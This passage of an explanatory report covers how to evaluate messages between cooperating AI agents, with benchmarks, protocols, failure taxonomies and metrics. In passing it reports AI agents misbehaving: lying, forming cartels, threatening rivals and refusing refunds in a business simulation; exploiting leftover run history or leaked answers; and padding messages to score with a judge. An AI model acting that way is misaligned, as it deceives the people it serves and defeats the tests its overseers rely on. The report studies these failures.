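# Evaluating communication between AI agents in deployed systems

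## Messages between AI agents and what it means to evaluate them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a company's payment system, and reading the results. Organisations increasingly run agents in groups whose members send one another requests, findings, warnings and instructions. One agent's output then becomes another's starting point, so errors such as a wrong figure or a missing caveat carry over. Evaluating this communication means finding out whether the messages contain what their recipients need, whether the recipients use them sensibly, and how the exchange affects the result.

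A single-agent test leaves most of this out because the agent works alone in a closed environment (a sandbox), where no other agent writes to it. The tester learns little about trust, here meaning acting on another agent's message without checking it, or about coordination, the way agents adjust their actions to one another so that their work fits together.

### What an agent is, and why organisations use several

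*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the outcomes back. The loop lets an agent try another approach when one fails. The recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs is called a trace, which an evaluator can read or score afterwards.

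A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. An organisation can build one by running several copies of the same model with different instructions. Each copy counts as a separate agent because it has its own context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next step. Information in one copy's context reaches the others only when it is sent in a message.

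One reason to divide a job among several agents is that conflicts build up inside a single agent as tasks grow, according to the research survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Instructions for different parts of the job interfere with each other, and the parts compete for room in the context and pull the agent towards different objectives. Organisations also end up with several agents because business units automate their own work independently, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes, and those units have to deal with one another. For example, a human resources agent that processes a new employee needs the IT department's agent to open accounts and the finance department's agent to set up pay.

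Some companies also want to run parts of a job at the same time. Programming tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let an agent delegate to subagents, which work in parallel under its direction. However, Zhang (2026) points out in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that this multiplies the cost of a run.

Critics of splitting work between agents include some vendors. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to use fewer subagents and how to move the subagents' work back into one main agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German summary of that advice, reports two reasons related to communication. First, every handoff between agents is a summary, which loses detail. Second, when each team in a large company builds its own subagent, each tests its own part but nobody measures the overall result.

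### Who writes to whom

Coding products tend to put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge. It breaks the job into pieces, gives each piece to a delegate and combines the results. Delegates exchange messages with the orchestrator but not with each other. Reid and colleagues observed in 2025 that delegates generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator describes a piece badly, a delegate can follow the description exactly, do the wrong thing and have no way to notice.

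A handoff is a message that passes a task, with its context, from one agent to the next. In customer service, a router agent may read a query and pass it to a specialist agent for billing or technical faults. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups for their 2026 framework, report that in such systems often only one agent is active at a time and the router passes on the original context in full. This leaves much less room for misunderstanding than when agents summarise the context.

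Peers have no hierarchy. They may share one goal, like agents jointly looking for the cause of a breakdown, or each may have its own standing task, like agents in separate departments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently as long as they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and responses, but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals and behaviour. Real systems mix these arrangements. In the "agent teams" described in Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026), a lead agent delegates to teammates, and the teammates also coordinate among themselves.

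In those consultations, which reflect the situation in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, with coding as the main exception. Different employees' agents did encounter each other by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

### Channels

Those accidental meetings are a reason to define a message broadly, as anything one agent writes that another agent reads. Files, comments and notes in shared storage all count. A channel is any medium that carries messages, whether or not anyone designed it to.

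Direct messages are the easiest channel to study because each one has a sender, a recipient and a time. Notes in shared memory are harder to study because any agent with access may read them, whether a minute or a month later, and may lack the context needed to understand them. A post in a forum or group chat reaches many readers at once, and they also see how others respond. Code repositories also carry messages, in comments, change descriptions and the code itself. An agent may act on a comment long after the agent that wrote it has finished its work and shut down.

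Agents can communicate through things that don't look like messages, such as file names. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. According to Reid and colleagues, in mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people there and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name matched the list. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. An evaluator who had read only the chat would have missed the file name, which caused much of the confusion.

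Channels increasingly connect agents that act for different people or organisations (their owners). *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists products that already allow this. A tool from the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add items to one group order. The workplace chat service Slack allows agents from different makers into channels used by the whole team. Each agent there serves its own user, and its obligations to the group are unclear.

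### What the protocols settle

Agents from different makers need a common format, which two open standards now under the Agentic AI Foundation provide. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an AI application reaches tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent that manages the kitchen's supplies. It reads the stock system through MCP, then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery. A supplier's agent may discuss the order over several turns and propose a substitute if an ingredient has run out.

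The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) prints a sample request in the current version. It has a slot for the kind of action (a tool call), one for the tool (search), one for the search term ("otters"), and others for the protocol version and the name of the application that is asking. A2A has more to arrange, because the other party is an agent and the work may take hours. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, boils it down to four objects:

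- an Agent Card, which describes what an agent can do and how to reach it;
- a Task, a unit of work with an identifier and a status;
- a Message, made up of text, raw data, links or structured fields;
- an Artifact, the product of the task.

In A2A, the remote agent is opaque to the client. The client can access that agent's card and the progress of the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

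These rules specify a message's form but do not ensure that it is true or relevant. A server can process the request about otters even if otters have nothing to do with what the user wanted to know. An agent that finishes an A2A task sets the status to "completed" itself, and the protocol includes no check of the work. A digital signature on an Agent Card lets a client confirm that nobody has altered the card since its publication, but the skills listed on it may still be exaggerated.

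Stricter message formats help with omissions. Reid and colleagues imagine a company chatbot that passes on an employee's request for a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot sends the request in plain text, the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to complete a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent sees that they are empty and asks for the missing details before booking. But a form only reveals the omissions its designer anticipated, and an agent can enter false information in a form as easily as it can write it in plain text.

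### An invented example: the $80 refund

Suppose a shop handles refunds with three agents. The intake agent talks to customers, the policy agent answers questions about the shop's rules, and the payment agent can move money. Refunds above $50 need a receipt. A customer asks for $80 back on a faulty kettle, and the agents write five messages.

| No. | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent | Policy agent | Asks which rule applies to an $80 refund on order 4417 |
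| 2 | Policy agent | Intake agent | Replies that refunds above $50 need a receipt |
| 3 | Intake agent | Payment agent | Hands over the task: refund $80 on order 4417 for a faulty kettle. Adds that it has checked the refund policy |
| 4 | Payment agent | Intake agent | Reports that it has sent $80 to the customer's card |
| 5 | Intake agent | Shared case file | Notes an $80 refund under the refund policy and closes the case |

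Everything in message 3 is true, and the intake agent did check the policy. However, the intake agent left out that it had not seen a receipt. The task looked ready to the payment agent, so it paid. The customer did have the receipt, but no one asked for it.

An evaluator can assess the final state, one agent's trace, a single message, or the joint trace, and whether the system did well depends on which one they choose.

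End-state evaluation scores only whether the task is in the correct final state after the agents have stopped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. An agent may say at the end of its trace that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The refund passes this evaluation because the shop owed the customer $80, the money arrived, and the case is closed.

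But the five messages would have been identical if the customer had had no receipt. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers who ask for such refunds do have one. A system that never asks for the receipt would then reach the correct final state 95 times out of 100, even though its handoff was defective every time. An evaluator could tighten the check by requiring a copy of the receipt in the case file, and this refund would then fail the check. However, evaluators choose what counts as part of the final state, and someone has to think of this requirement beforehand.

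If an evaluator reads only one agent's trace, the verdict depends on which agent's trace it is. Nothing looks wrong in the payment agent's trace. The agent received a task from another agent that normally sends legitimate ones, called the payment tool with the right amount and order number, and reported back truthfully. The policy agent gave the right rule. The fault is visible only in the intake agent's trace, where the agent received the rule and then handed off the task without asking the customer anything or getting a receipt. Even that trace doesn't show whether the payment agent looked up the receipt itself before paying.

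Read on its own, the handoff in message 3 seems fine. It gives an amount, an order number and a reason, but it doesn't mention that the receipt is missing. An evaluator, whether a person or a judge model (a language model that labels or scores the output of other models), can recognize this failure only by knowing that the rule requires a receipt and that the sender had not seen one. Even a good message would not have guaranteed a good result, since the intake agent could have flagged the missing receipt and the payment agent could have paid anyway.

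The joint trace consists of the traces of all the agents in a system, linked by the messages between them. An evaluator can use it to follow the receipt requirement from one agent to the next. The requirement reaches the intake agent in message 2 but is missing from message 3, the payment agent acts on message 3 without a check, and message 5 leaves a note that would lead any later reader to conclude that everything was in order. With the joint trace, the correct result looks like luck, and the evaluator can see where to repair the system. Assembling the joint trace is laborious, however. Reid and colleagues stress that context, reasoning and decisions are scattered across the agents, with no single record containing them all. If the payment agent belonged to a bank, the bank might not hand over its part.

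### Where evaluators put their effort

An evaluator needs a setting as well as something to evaluate. In a staged multi-agent test, researchers set up several agents and control what they know and want. In live use, agents operate with real users, real services or lasting access to the outside world. Most public evidence so far comes from benchmarks, laboratories and one large incident, with much less from commercial deployments. There are four competing views on what to do.

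Some argue that people care about results, so evaluators should check the final state and let the agents communicate however they like. Others answer that a correct result can rest on luck, and would have evaluators score the messages themselves. Advocates of staged tests want to run several agents together under controlled conditions, because an experimenter who decides what each agent knows can work out what caused a failure. Those who would study live use doubt that anyone can anticipate what agents will encounter, and write to each other, once real users and services are involved.

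## The case for judging a system by its results

A shop that automates its refunds wants the right customers to receive the right amount, and may not care how its agents arrange this. On this view, the agents' messages are worth examining only when the result is wrong.

Many different conversations can lead to a correct result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a deployed product in which a lead agent plans a search and subagents carry out parts of it in parallel. From the same starting point, one agent may search three sources and another ten, and both may find the answer. The developers rarely know the right steps in advance, so they usually can't evaluate a run by comparing it with a prescribed list of steps. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises that when a coding agent may take an unexpected but correct path, developers should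 check whether it solved the problem safely rather than insist on a fixed sequence of tool calls.

Scoring the messages also gives agents a reason to write for the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how developers train groups of agents. It lists "over-communication" as a recurring failure, in which orchestrators send more messages because a judge awards points for each one. The extra messages may not help with the task. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had assistants with private calendars schedule meetings together, and found that the volume of messages did not predict less disruptive schedules. Zhang also mentions LatentMAS, whose agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, which improved its results without further training. An evaluator could still check that system's answers,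 even though there is no wording to score.

The case for judging a system by its results is strongest when one agent calls another like a tool, with defined inputs and outputs. Suppose the shop's policy agent accepts only an amount and a product type, and returns only a rule. Developers can send it several hundred requests, compare the replies with the rulebook, and then test the whole refund system. The requests can't include a misleading remark, so there may be little else in the agents' communication to examine.

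A subagent is less comparable to a tool when it receives requests in free text. In Anthropic's research system, the subagents could not talk to one another, and the lead agent waited for them to finish. But the lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved, so developers who take this approach need to test the whole system again after changing any part.

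### How end-state evaluation works

To evaluate the refund system by its final state, an evaluator first builds a test copy of the shop's database with order 4417 and the customer's card in it. The evaluator then writes down what the database should contain at the end, and works out one solution by hand to make sure the task is possible. The agents run until they stop. A program then compares the database with the expected one and ignores every message the agents wrote.

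Each run has to start from a clean copy of the test environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier runs. For long jobs, Anthropic suggests checking at set points whether particular changes have happened, and giving partial credit. A system that verifies the customer but fails to pay then scores better than one that fails immediately.

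The $80 refund passed its end-state check even though no agent had asked for the receipt. Defenders of the method reasonably answer that the evaluator can add a second customer who has no receipt. That case should end with no refund, so the system would fail it, and the evaluator would find the defect without reading any messages. Anthropic recommends including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't.

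Final-state checks can also be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better outcome. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, the same model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness. Although Anthropic advises grading what an agent produces rather than the path it took, it therefore doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

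### Repeated runs

The same agents may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. A measure called pass^k gives the probability that all of k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass^k = *p*^k

Pass^k measures the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k measures the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, which is about 98% for the same agent. Pass@k may be enough for a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep the one that works, but a shop needs pass^k because every customer expects a correct refund.

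Pass^k is useful for groups of agents because it makes intermittent faults more visible. If a handoff loses a vital detail once in ten runs and everything else works, a single run succeeds 90% of the time, but ten runs in a row all succeed only 35% of the time. The measure does not show that the handoff caused the failures.

### Comparing a group with one agent

A success rate alone doesn't show whether dividing the job among several agents helped. For that, evaluators give the same job to a single agent. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, express the comparison as one number. Their benchmark contains 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting it. They split the data equally among 2 to 100 copies of a model, which must exchange information to solve the task, and count the share of copies that submit the correct answer. In the comparison run,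 a single agent gets all the data and communicates with nobody. The Relative Coordination Cost (RCC) of using k agents is

RCC = 1 − SR(N = k) / SR(N = 1)

where SR is the success rate and N the number of agents. Take the hardest tasks, in which any agent may need data from any other. One copy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time and a pair of copies 41%, so the RCC was 1 − 41/80, or about 49%. The pair lost roughly half of what the single agent could do. At the ten-agent size the rates were 60% and 9%, for an RCC of 85%. The single agent did worse there as well because Liu and colleagues increase the total amount of data with the number of agents.

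Because the RCC is a ratio, it can be similar for very different losses. On the easiest tasks at the 100-agent size, the single agent succeeded 20% of the time and the group 10%, giving an RCC of 50%. The pair above had almost the same RCC, although it lost 39 percentage points and the group lost 10. Readers need both success rates to interpret the RCC.

The RCC also doesn't identify the cause of a loss. Liu and colleagues had to go through the logs to find it. Some agents submitted an answer too early, including one that had contacted only 28 of the 100 agents. Some groups never agreed on an answer, and some agents received all the data but miscalculated. Each of these faults needs a different fix. The benchmark used copies of three open-weight models from 2025, so the size of these losses may not carry over to newer models or to groups that mix different models.

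A single-agent baseline would be unrealistic for some jobs because the participants can't pool their information. In CalBench, each assistant sees only its own user's calendar, so Zou and colleagues instead compare the agents with a conventional solver that sees every calendar and finds the least disruptive schedule. When some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick each had about 77% of their meetings scheduled, but GPT-5.4 Mini caused 1.49 units of avoidable disruption per game and Llama 4 Maverick caused 0.24. An evaluator who checked only whether meetings were scheduled would have rated the two models equally. This is a reason to define the result more carefully, which doesn't by itself require reading the agents' messages.

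### When the results show no difference

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, show that coordination is hard to judge by its results when the effects are small. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which models play the customer and the shop's agent, and a program then checks the shop's database. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles in 100 tasks, with two attempts at each.

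One experiment tested whether a failed first attempt could help the second. After each failure, the software saved the last three tool calls as warnings in a shared store. In a design called "pull", the agent making the second attempt received a summary of the warnings at the start. In "intercept", the software attached a warning to a tool's response whenever the agent repeated a stored call exactly. A baseline without coordination ignored the store. All three versions succeeded on 54% of second attempts.

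Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran a paired comparison, giving each design the same tasks and comparing the outcomes task by task. They focused on tasks that both designs had failed at first, because the store contained warnings for both only in those cases. Only the tasks that one design then passed and the other failed again give information about which is better, because the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Tasks | Success on second attempt | Wins, losses, ties | Informative pairs |
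|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull against intercept | 29 | 28% and 28% | 5, 5, 19 | 10 |
| Pull against no coordination | 28 | 14% and 29% | 2, 6, 20 | 8 |
| Intercept against no coordination | 35 | 20% and 34% | 6, 11, 18 | 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report "no detectable effect" and rightly decline to conclude that coordination had no effect. With eight informative pairs, a design must win all eight to reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. If pull's true win rate were 75%, it would win all eight only 10% of the time (0.75⁸), so the test would miss this large advantage nine times in ten. With 17 pairs, a design needs 13 wins, and the test would still miss the same advantage more than 40% of the time. Pull's two wins in eight are compatible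 with a true win rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, which could mean serious harm or a moderate benefit.

The first attempts showed how much results varied by chance. The store was still empty, so no warning could make a difference, and the code sent the model equivalent requests under intercept and the baseline. Yet the baseline led intercept by 10 percentage points. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated all 100 tasks, that gap was zero. Pull led intercept by 18 points in the first round, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons, but trailed it by 3 points in the second. They withdrew their proposed explanation for pull's lead. Over both rounds, the baseline and intercept differed by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12.

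Part of this variation arises because the model's interface offers no way to fix its random choices. If the simulated customer phrases one reply differently, the rest of the conversation can change. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that, with this much variation, an evaluator needs 249 paired tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement and 1,003 for a 5-point one, but the retail benchmark has 114 public tasks.

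They also looked at ten recent papers on coordination and found that seven reported gains below 12 points, including the 6-point advantage of direct messages over broadcasts for GPT-OSS-120B in Silo-Bench. They stress that these papers used other models, tasks and measures, so any of the gains may be real. Chance variation also differed between setups. In smaller tests, it was close to zero on airline tasks and ranged from 3 to 20 points on retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an evaluator has to measure it for each system.

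End-state evaluation therefore works well for large effects but takes many runs to detect small ones, because each run yields only a pass or a fail. It also did not explain Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's result, so they had a judge model examine 30 failed attempts. In 77% of them, the judge placed the cause earlier than the calls that the software had saved, so the warnings may often have been about the wrong actions. This diagnosis rests on one judge model, and they treat it as a hypothesis.

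### Skilled communicators can still fail together

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) found that good messages do not always go with good results, so an evaluator cannot score one in place of the other. In the paper's benchmark, three "directors" each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks. They send instructions to a "builder", which sees only their messages and the unfinished structure, and adds or removes one block per turn. Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors, always with the same model as builder.

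A judge model scored each director's message on questions such as whether it added new information and used the director's own view. The seven proprietary models, which the study calls frontier models, averaged 0.642 on these questions, and the eight open-weight models averaged 0.502. But the open-weight models scored higher on how closely the structure matched the target after 20 turns, averaging 0.525 compared with 0.387 for the proprietary models.

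Nath and colleagues trace this to corrections. Directors that made good use of their own view noticed more apparent errors and asked the builder to remove more blocks. Even when each message was sensible, the three together could be unhelpful, because each director might want a different block removed and the builder spent its limited turns taking the structure apart.

The study shows that an evaluator can't assume success from the quality of individual messages, but the comparison doesn't show that better communicators generally make worse teams. The proprietary group included small, older models such as GPT-4o mini, but also Gemini 3 Flash, the best model at directing the builder. GPT-4o mini also served as the judge, and no human checked its scores. One result does support evaluating the messages themselves. When the judge model assessed whether the directors' messages were *jointly* sufficient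 for a correct move, its scores separated the turns in which the builder made a recommended move from those in which it didn't.

### Coordination or extra computing?

The main objection to judging by results is that a group can succeed without coordinating. Suppose an agent solves a problem 30% of the time. Five copies that never communicate will produce at least one correct answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so if a program can recognise the correct answer, the group scores 83%. An end-state evaluation would show a large improvement over the single agent, although all of it came from extra computing.

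Zhang reviewed work on orchestration traces, which are records of how a group of agents divides, delegates and combines its work, and found that most benchmarks can't rule this out because they report only task success. Zhang recommends that they also report how efficiently the agents worked in parallel, how well they collaborated, and the overhead of their communication, including its cost and how far one bad message spreads. No open benchmark in the review covered all four. The review covers selected works up to early May 2026, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is across the field. Measures such as GEMMAS address the same gap by examining the pattern of messages within a group.

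In Anthropic's internal research tests, a group of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic also reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as ordinary chats, while single agents use about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

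A customer who gets a better answer may not mind where it came from, provided the price is acceptable. But testing whether the agents communicate well requires comparing the group with a single agent, or with agents that can't communicate, on the same total token budget. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment of this kind in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Once the researchers accounted for tokens, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working independently. An equal budget rules out extra tokens as an explanation for a group's success, but the solo and group setups can still differ in what each agent knows and which tools it has.

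Some critics would go further and assess everything an agent does on the way to its result. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring planning, tool use and recovery from errors as well as success. An agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more would get the lowest safety rating, however well it performs otherwise. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the scheme in deployments.

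### What laboratories test with several agents

When AI laboratories release a major new model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reported on 26 August 2026 that these cards contained almost no tests with several agents. The exceptions were some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. In its summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities it tested.

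Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives BrowseComp scores of 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent setup. BrowseComp tests results, so the gap of less than 3 points does not show whether the exchange between the agents contributed anything. The card also shows why the route to an answer matters. Anthropic found that 11 answers in the multi-agent run relied on unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, only eight answers were still correct.

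Anderson's count describes that summer's cards and may no longer hold, since laboratories have released newer models since August. The distinction between capability and conduct matters for later cards too. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing businesses and try to make money. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. A score based only on earnings could have counted a profitable cartel as a success.

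## The case for scoring the messages themselves

A score for the result can show developers that a system failed without showing them why. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a supervisor agent that repeatedly failed to log in to a phone service. The final state shows only an unfinished task, but the messages show that the agent in charge of the phone service never told the supervisor what format the username needed, and that the supervisor never asked.

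Proponents of scoring messages argue from such cases that the messages show what to repair. They add that messages also show faults in runs that end well, such as the missing receipt check in the $80 refund. Almost all the evidence for both claims comes from benchmark tasks that researchers ran themselves, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

### Labelling failures

Cemri and colleagues created a list of 14 failure types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 joint traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and spent over 20 hours apiece on the work. They started without a list of expected failures, described what they saw, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled five runs at a time, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. After three such rounds, a judge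 model applied the list to 1,642 runs.

| Group | Failure type | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The agents break a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | The agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
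| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that another needs | 0.85% |
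| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | The agents stop too early | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the work properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gets it wrong | 9.1% |

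Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the labels, but this figure does not measure the share of failures that bad messages cause. The largest item in the group is reasoning–action mismatch, which an agent can commit without communicating with anyone. Without that item, the group's share falls to 19%. Some failures in the other groups do involve messages, such as when an agent accepts a colleague's work without checking it.

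Information withholding, which caused the failed logins, has the smallest share. It may be rare, but it is also hard to spot, because a labeller has to notice that something is missing from the text.

### How far labellers agree

Labels are useful only if different labellers assign the same ones. The plain rate of agreement can be misleading here, because most of the 14 failure types are absent from any given run. Two labellers who hardly ever report a failure will agree most of the time, even if they never find the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

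κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The judge model for MAST was OpenAI's o1, which received the definitions, the run and a few human-labelled examples. It agreed with the human experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement of about 74%, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) is roughly 0.77. The judge found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. When Cemri and colleagues left out the examples, agreement fell only to 89%, but kappa fell to 0.58.

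The human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88 in their final rounds. That is high, but they had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements, and each round covered only five runs. On two systems not used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79. Annotators who have only the written definitions might agree less.

### Where the labelled runs came from

Cemri and colleagues collected the MAST data by running seven open-source frameworks on benchmark tasks, such as school mathematics problems or writing a chess program. The page for their published dataset, *MAD*, lists the same sources, but later papers sometimes wrongly call the data production traces. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company whose agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. The researchers also looked at Manus, a commercial agent product, but left it out because they could not obtain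 its full traces.

The percentages therefore describe particular research systems running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The mix of failures varied even among these systems. The agents built for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, often stopped too early, while those in OpenManus tended to repeat steps. A company would need to label its own runs to learn where its system fails.

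Two later projects move in that direction. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, because a single success rate didn't show developers where those agents went wrong. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents software that derives a new set of labels from each system's traces. The software accepts a set only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces not used to create it. MAST's fixed list remained a strong baseline in the paper's experiments, so a developer could reasonably start with it.

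Cemri and colleagues also tried to use the labels to repair systems. In ChatDev, an agent acting as product chief sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. Clearer role instructions raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new workflow, in which the agents kept revising until the technology chief was satisfied with all reviews, raised it to 40.6%. With only 32 tasks, these gains amount to three and five extra programs. Gains of this size could be partly luck, given how much Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's results changed when they repeated the same tests. On a larger set of coding problems, the new workflow raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

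### Measuring the pattern of messages

Labelling requires someone to read each run. *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows, and calculates two measures from it.

The Information Diversity Score (IDS) measures how different the linked agents' outputs are:

IDS = Σ w_ij (1 − s_ij) / Σ w_ij

The sums run over all pairs of agents. The similarity s_ij is the average of two scores, one based on the words the agents use and the other on the meaning of their text. The weight w_ij depends on how the pair is connected:

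w_ij = max(S_ij, S_ji) + max(T_ij, T_ji)

S_ij is 1 if agent i can send its output directly to agent j, and T_ij is 1 if agent j's output depends on an earlier output from agent i. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose agent A sends its solution to a maths problem to agent B, and B sends its own solution to agent C. A and B have both kinds of connection, so their weight is 2. B and C have only a direct link, with a weight of 1, and A and C have no link. If the similarity is 0.9 between A and B and 0.3 between B and C, then

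IDS = (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.30

The Unnecessary Path Ratio (UPR) is the share of paths through the graph that contribute too little:

UPR = 1 − (number of necessary paths) / (number of all paths)

Lee and colleagues count a path as necessary if at least half of the agents on it gave the correct answer. The example has three paths with at least one arrow: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. If only C answered correctly, the shares of correct agents on these paths are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Only the path from B to C is necessary, so the UPR is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

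The example also shows that the UPR doesn't reliably identify unnecessary paths. If A, B and C had all given the same correct answer, every path would count as necessary and the UPR would be 0, although B and C might have added nothing. If C had found the right answer by spotting A's mistake, the path from A would still count as unnecessary. The UPR also depends on the result, because calculating it requires the correct answer. The IDS doesn't require the answer, but an irrelevant message can raise it as easily as a useful one.

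Lee and colleagues compared two groups of agents on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. In the first group, every agent could write to every other, while in the second, an optimisation method had chosen the links. The second group's accuracy was 2.1% higher in relative terms (87.4% against 85.6%), its IDS was 12.8% higher (0.44 against 0.39), and its UPR was 80% lower (0.08 against 0.40). So two groups with similar accuracy can have very different exchanges. But GSM8K dates from 2021 and is easy for current models, and the agents ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One of the four agents was also told to propose plausible wrong solutions, so some paths contain wrong answers by design.

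The measures did not track success consistently either. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, a different optimisation method had a UPR of 0.97 and scored 87.1%, while the fully connected group had a UPR of 0.42 and scored 88.9%. A developer who sees a high UPR could look for wasted messages and save money, but UPR would be a poor predictor of which group gets more answers right.

### Checking what the messages contain

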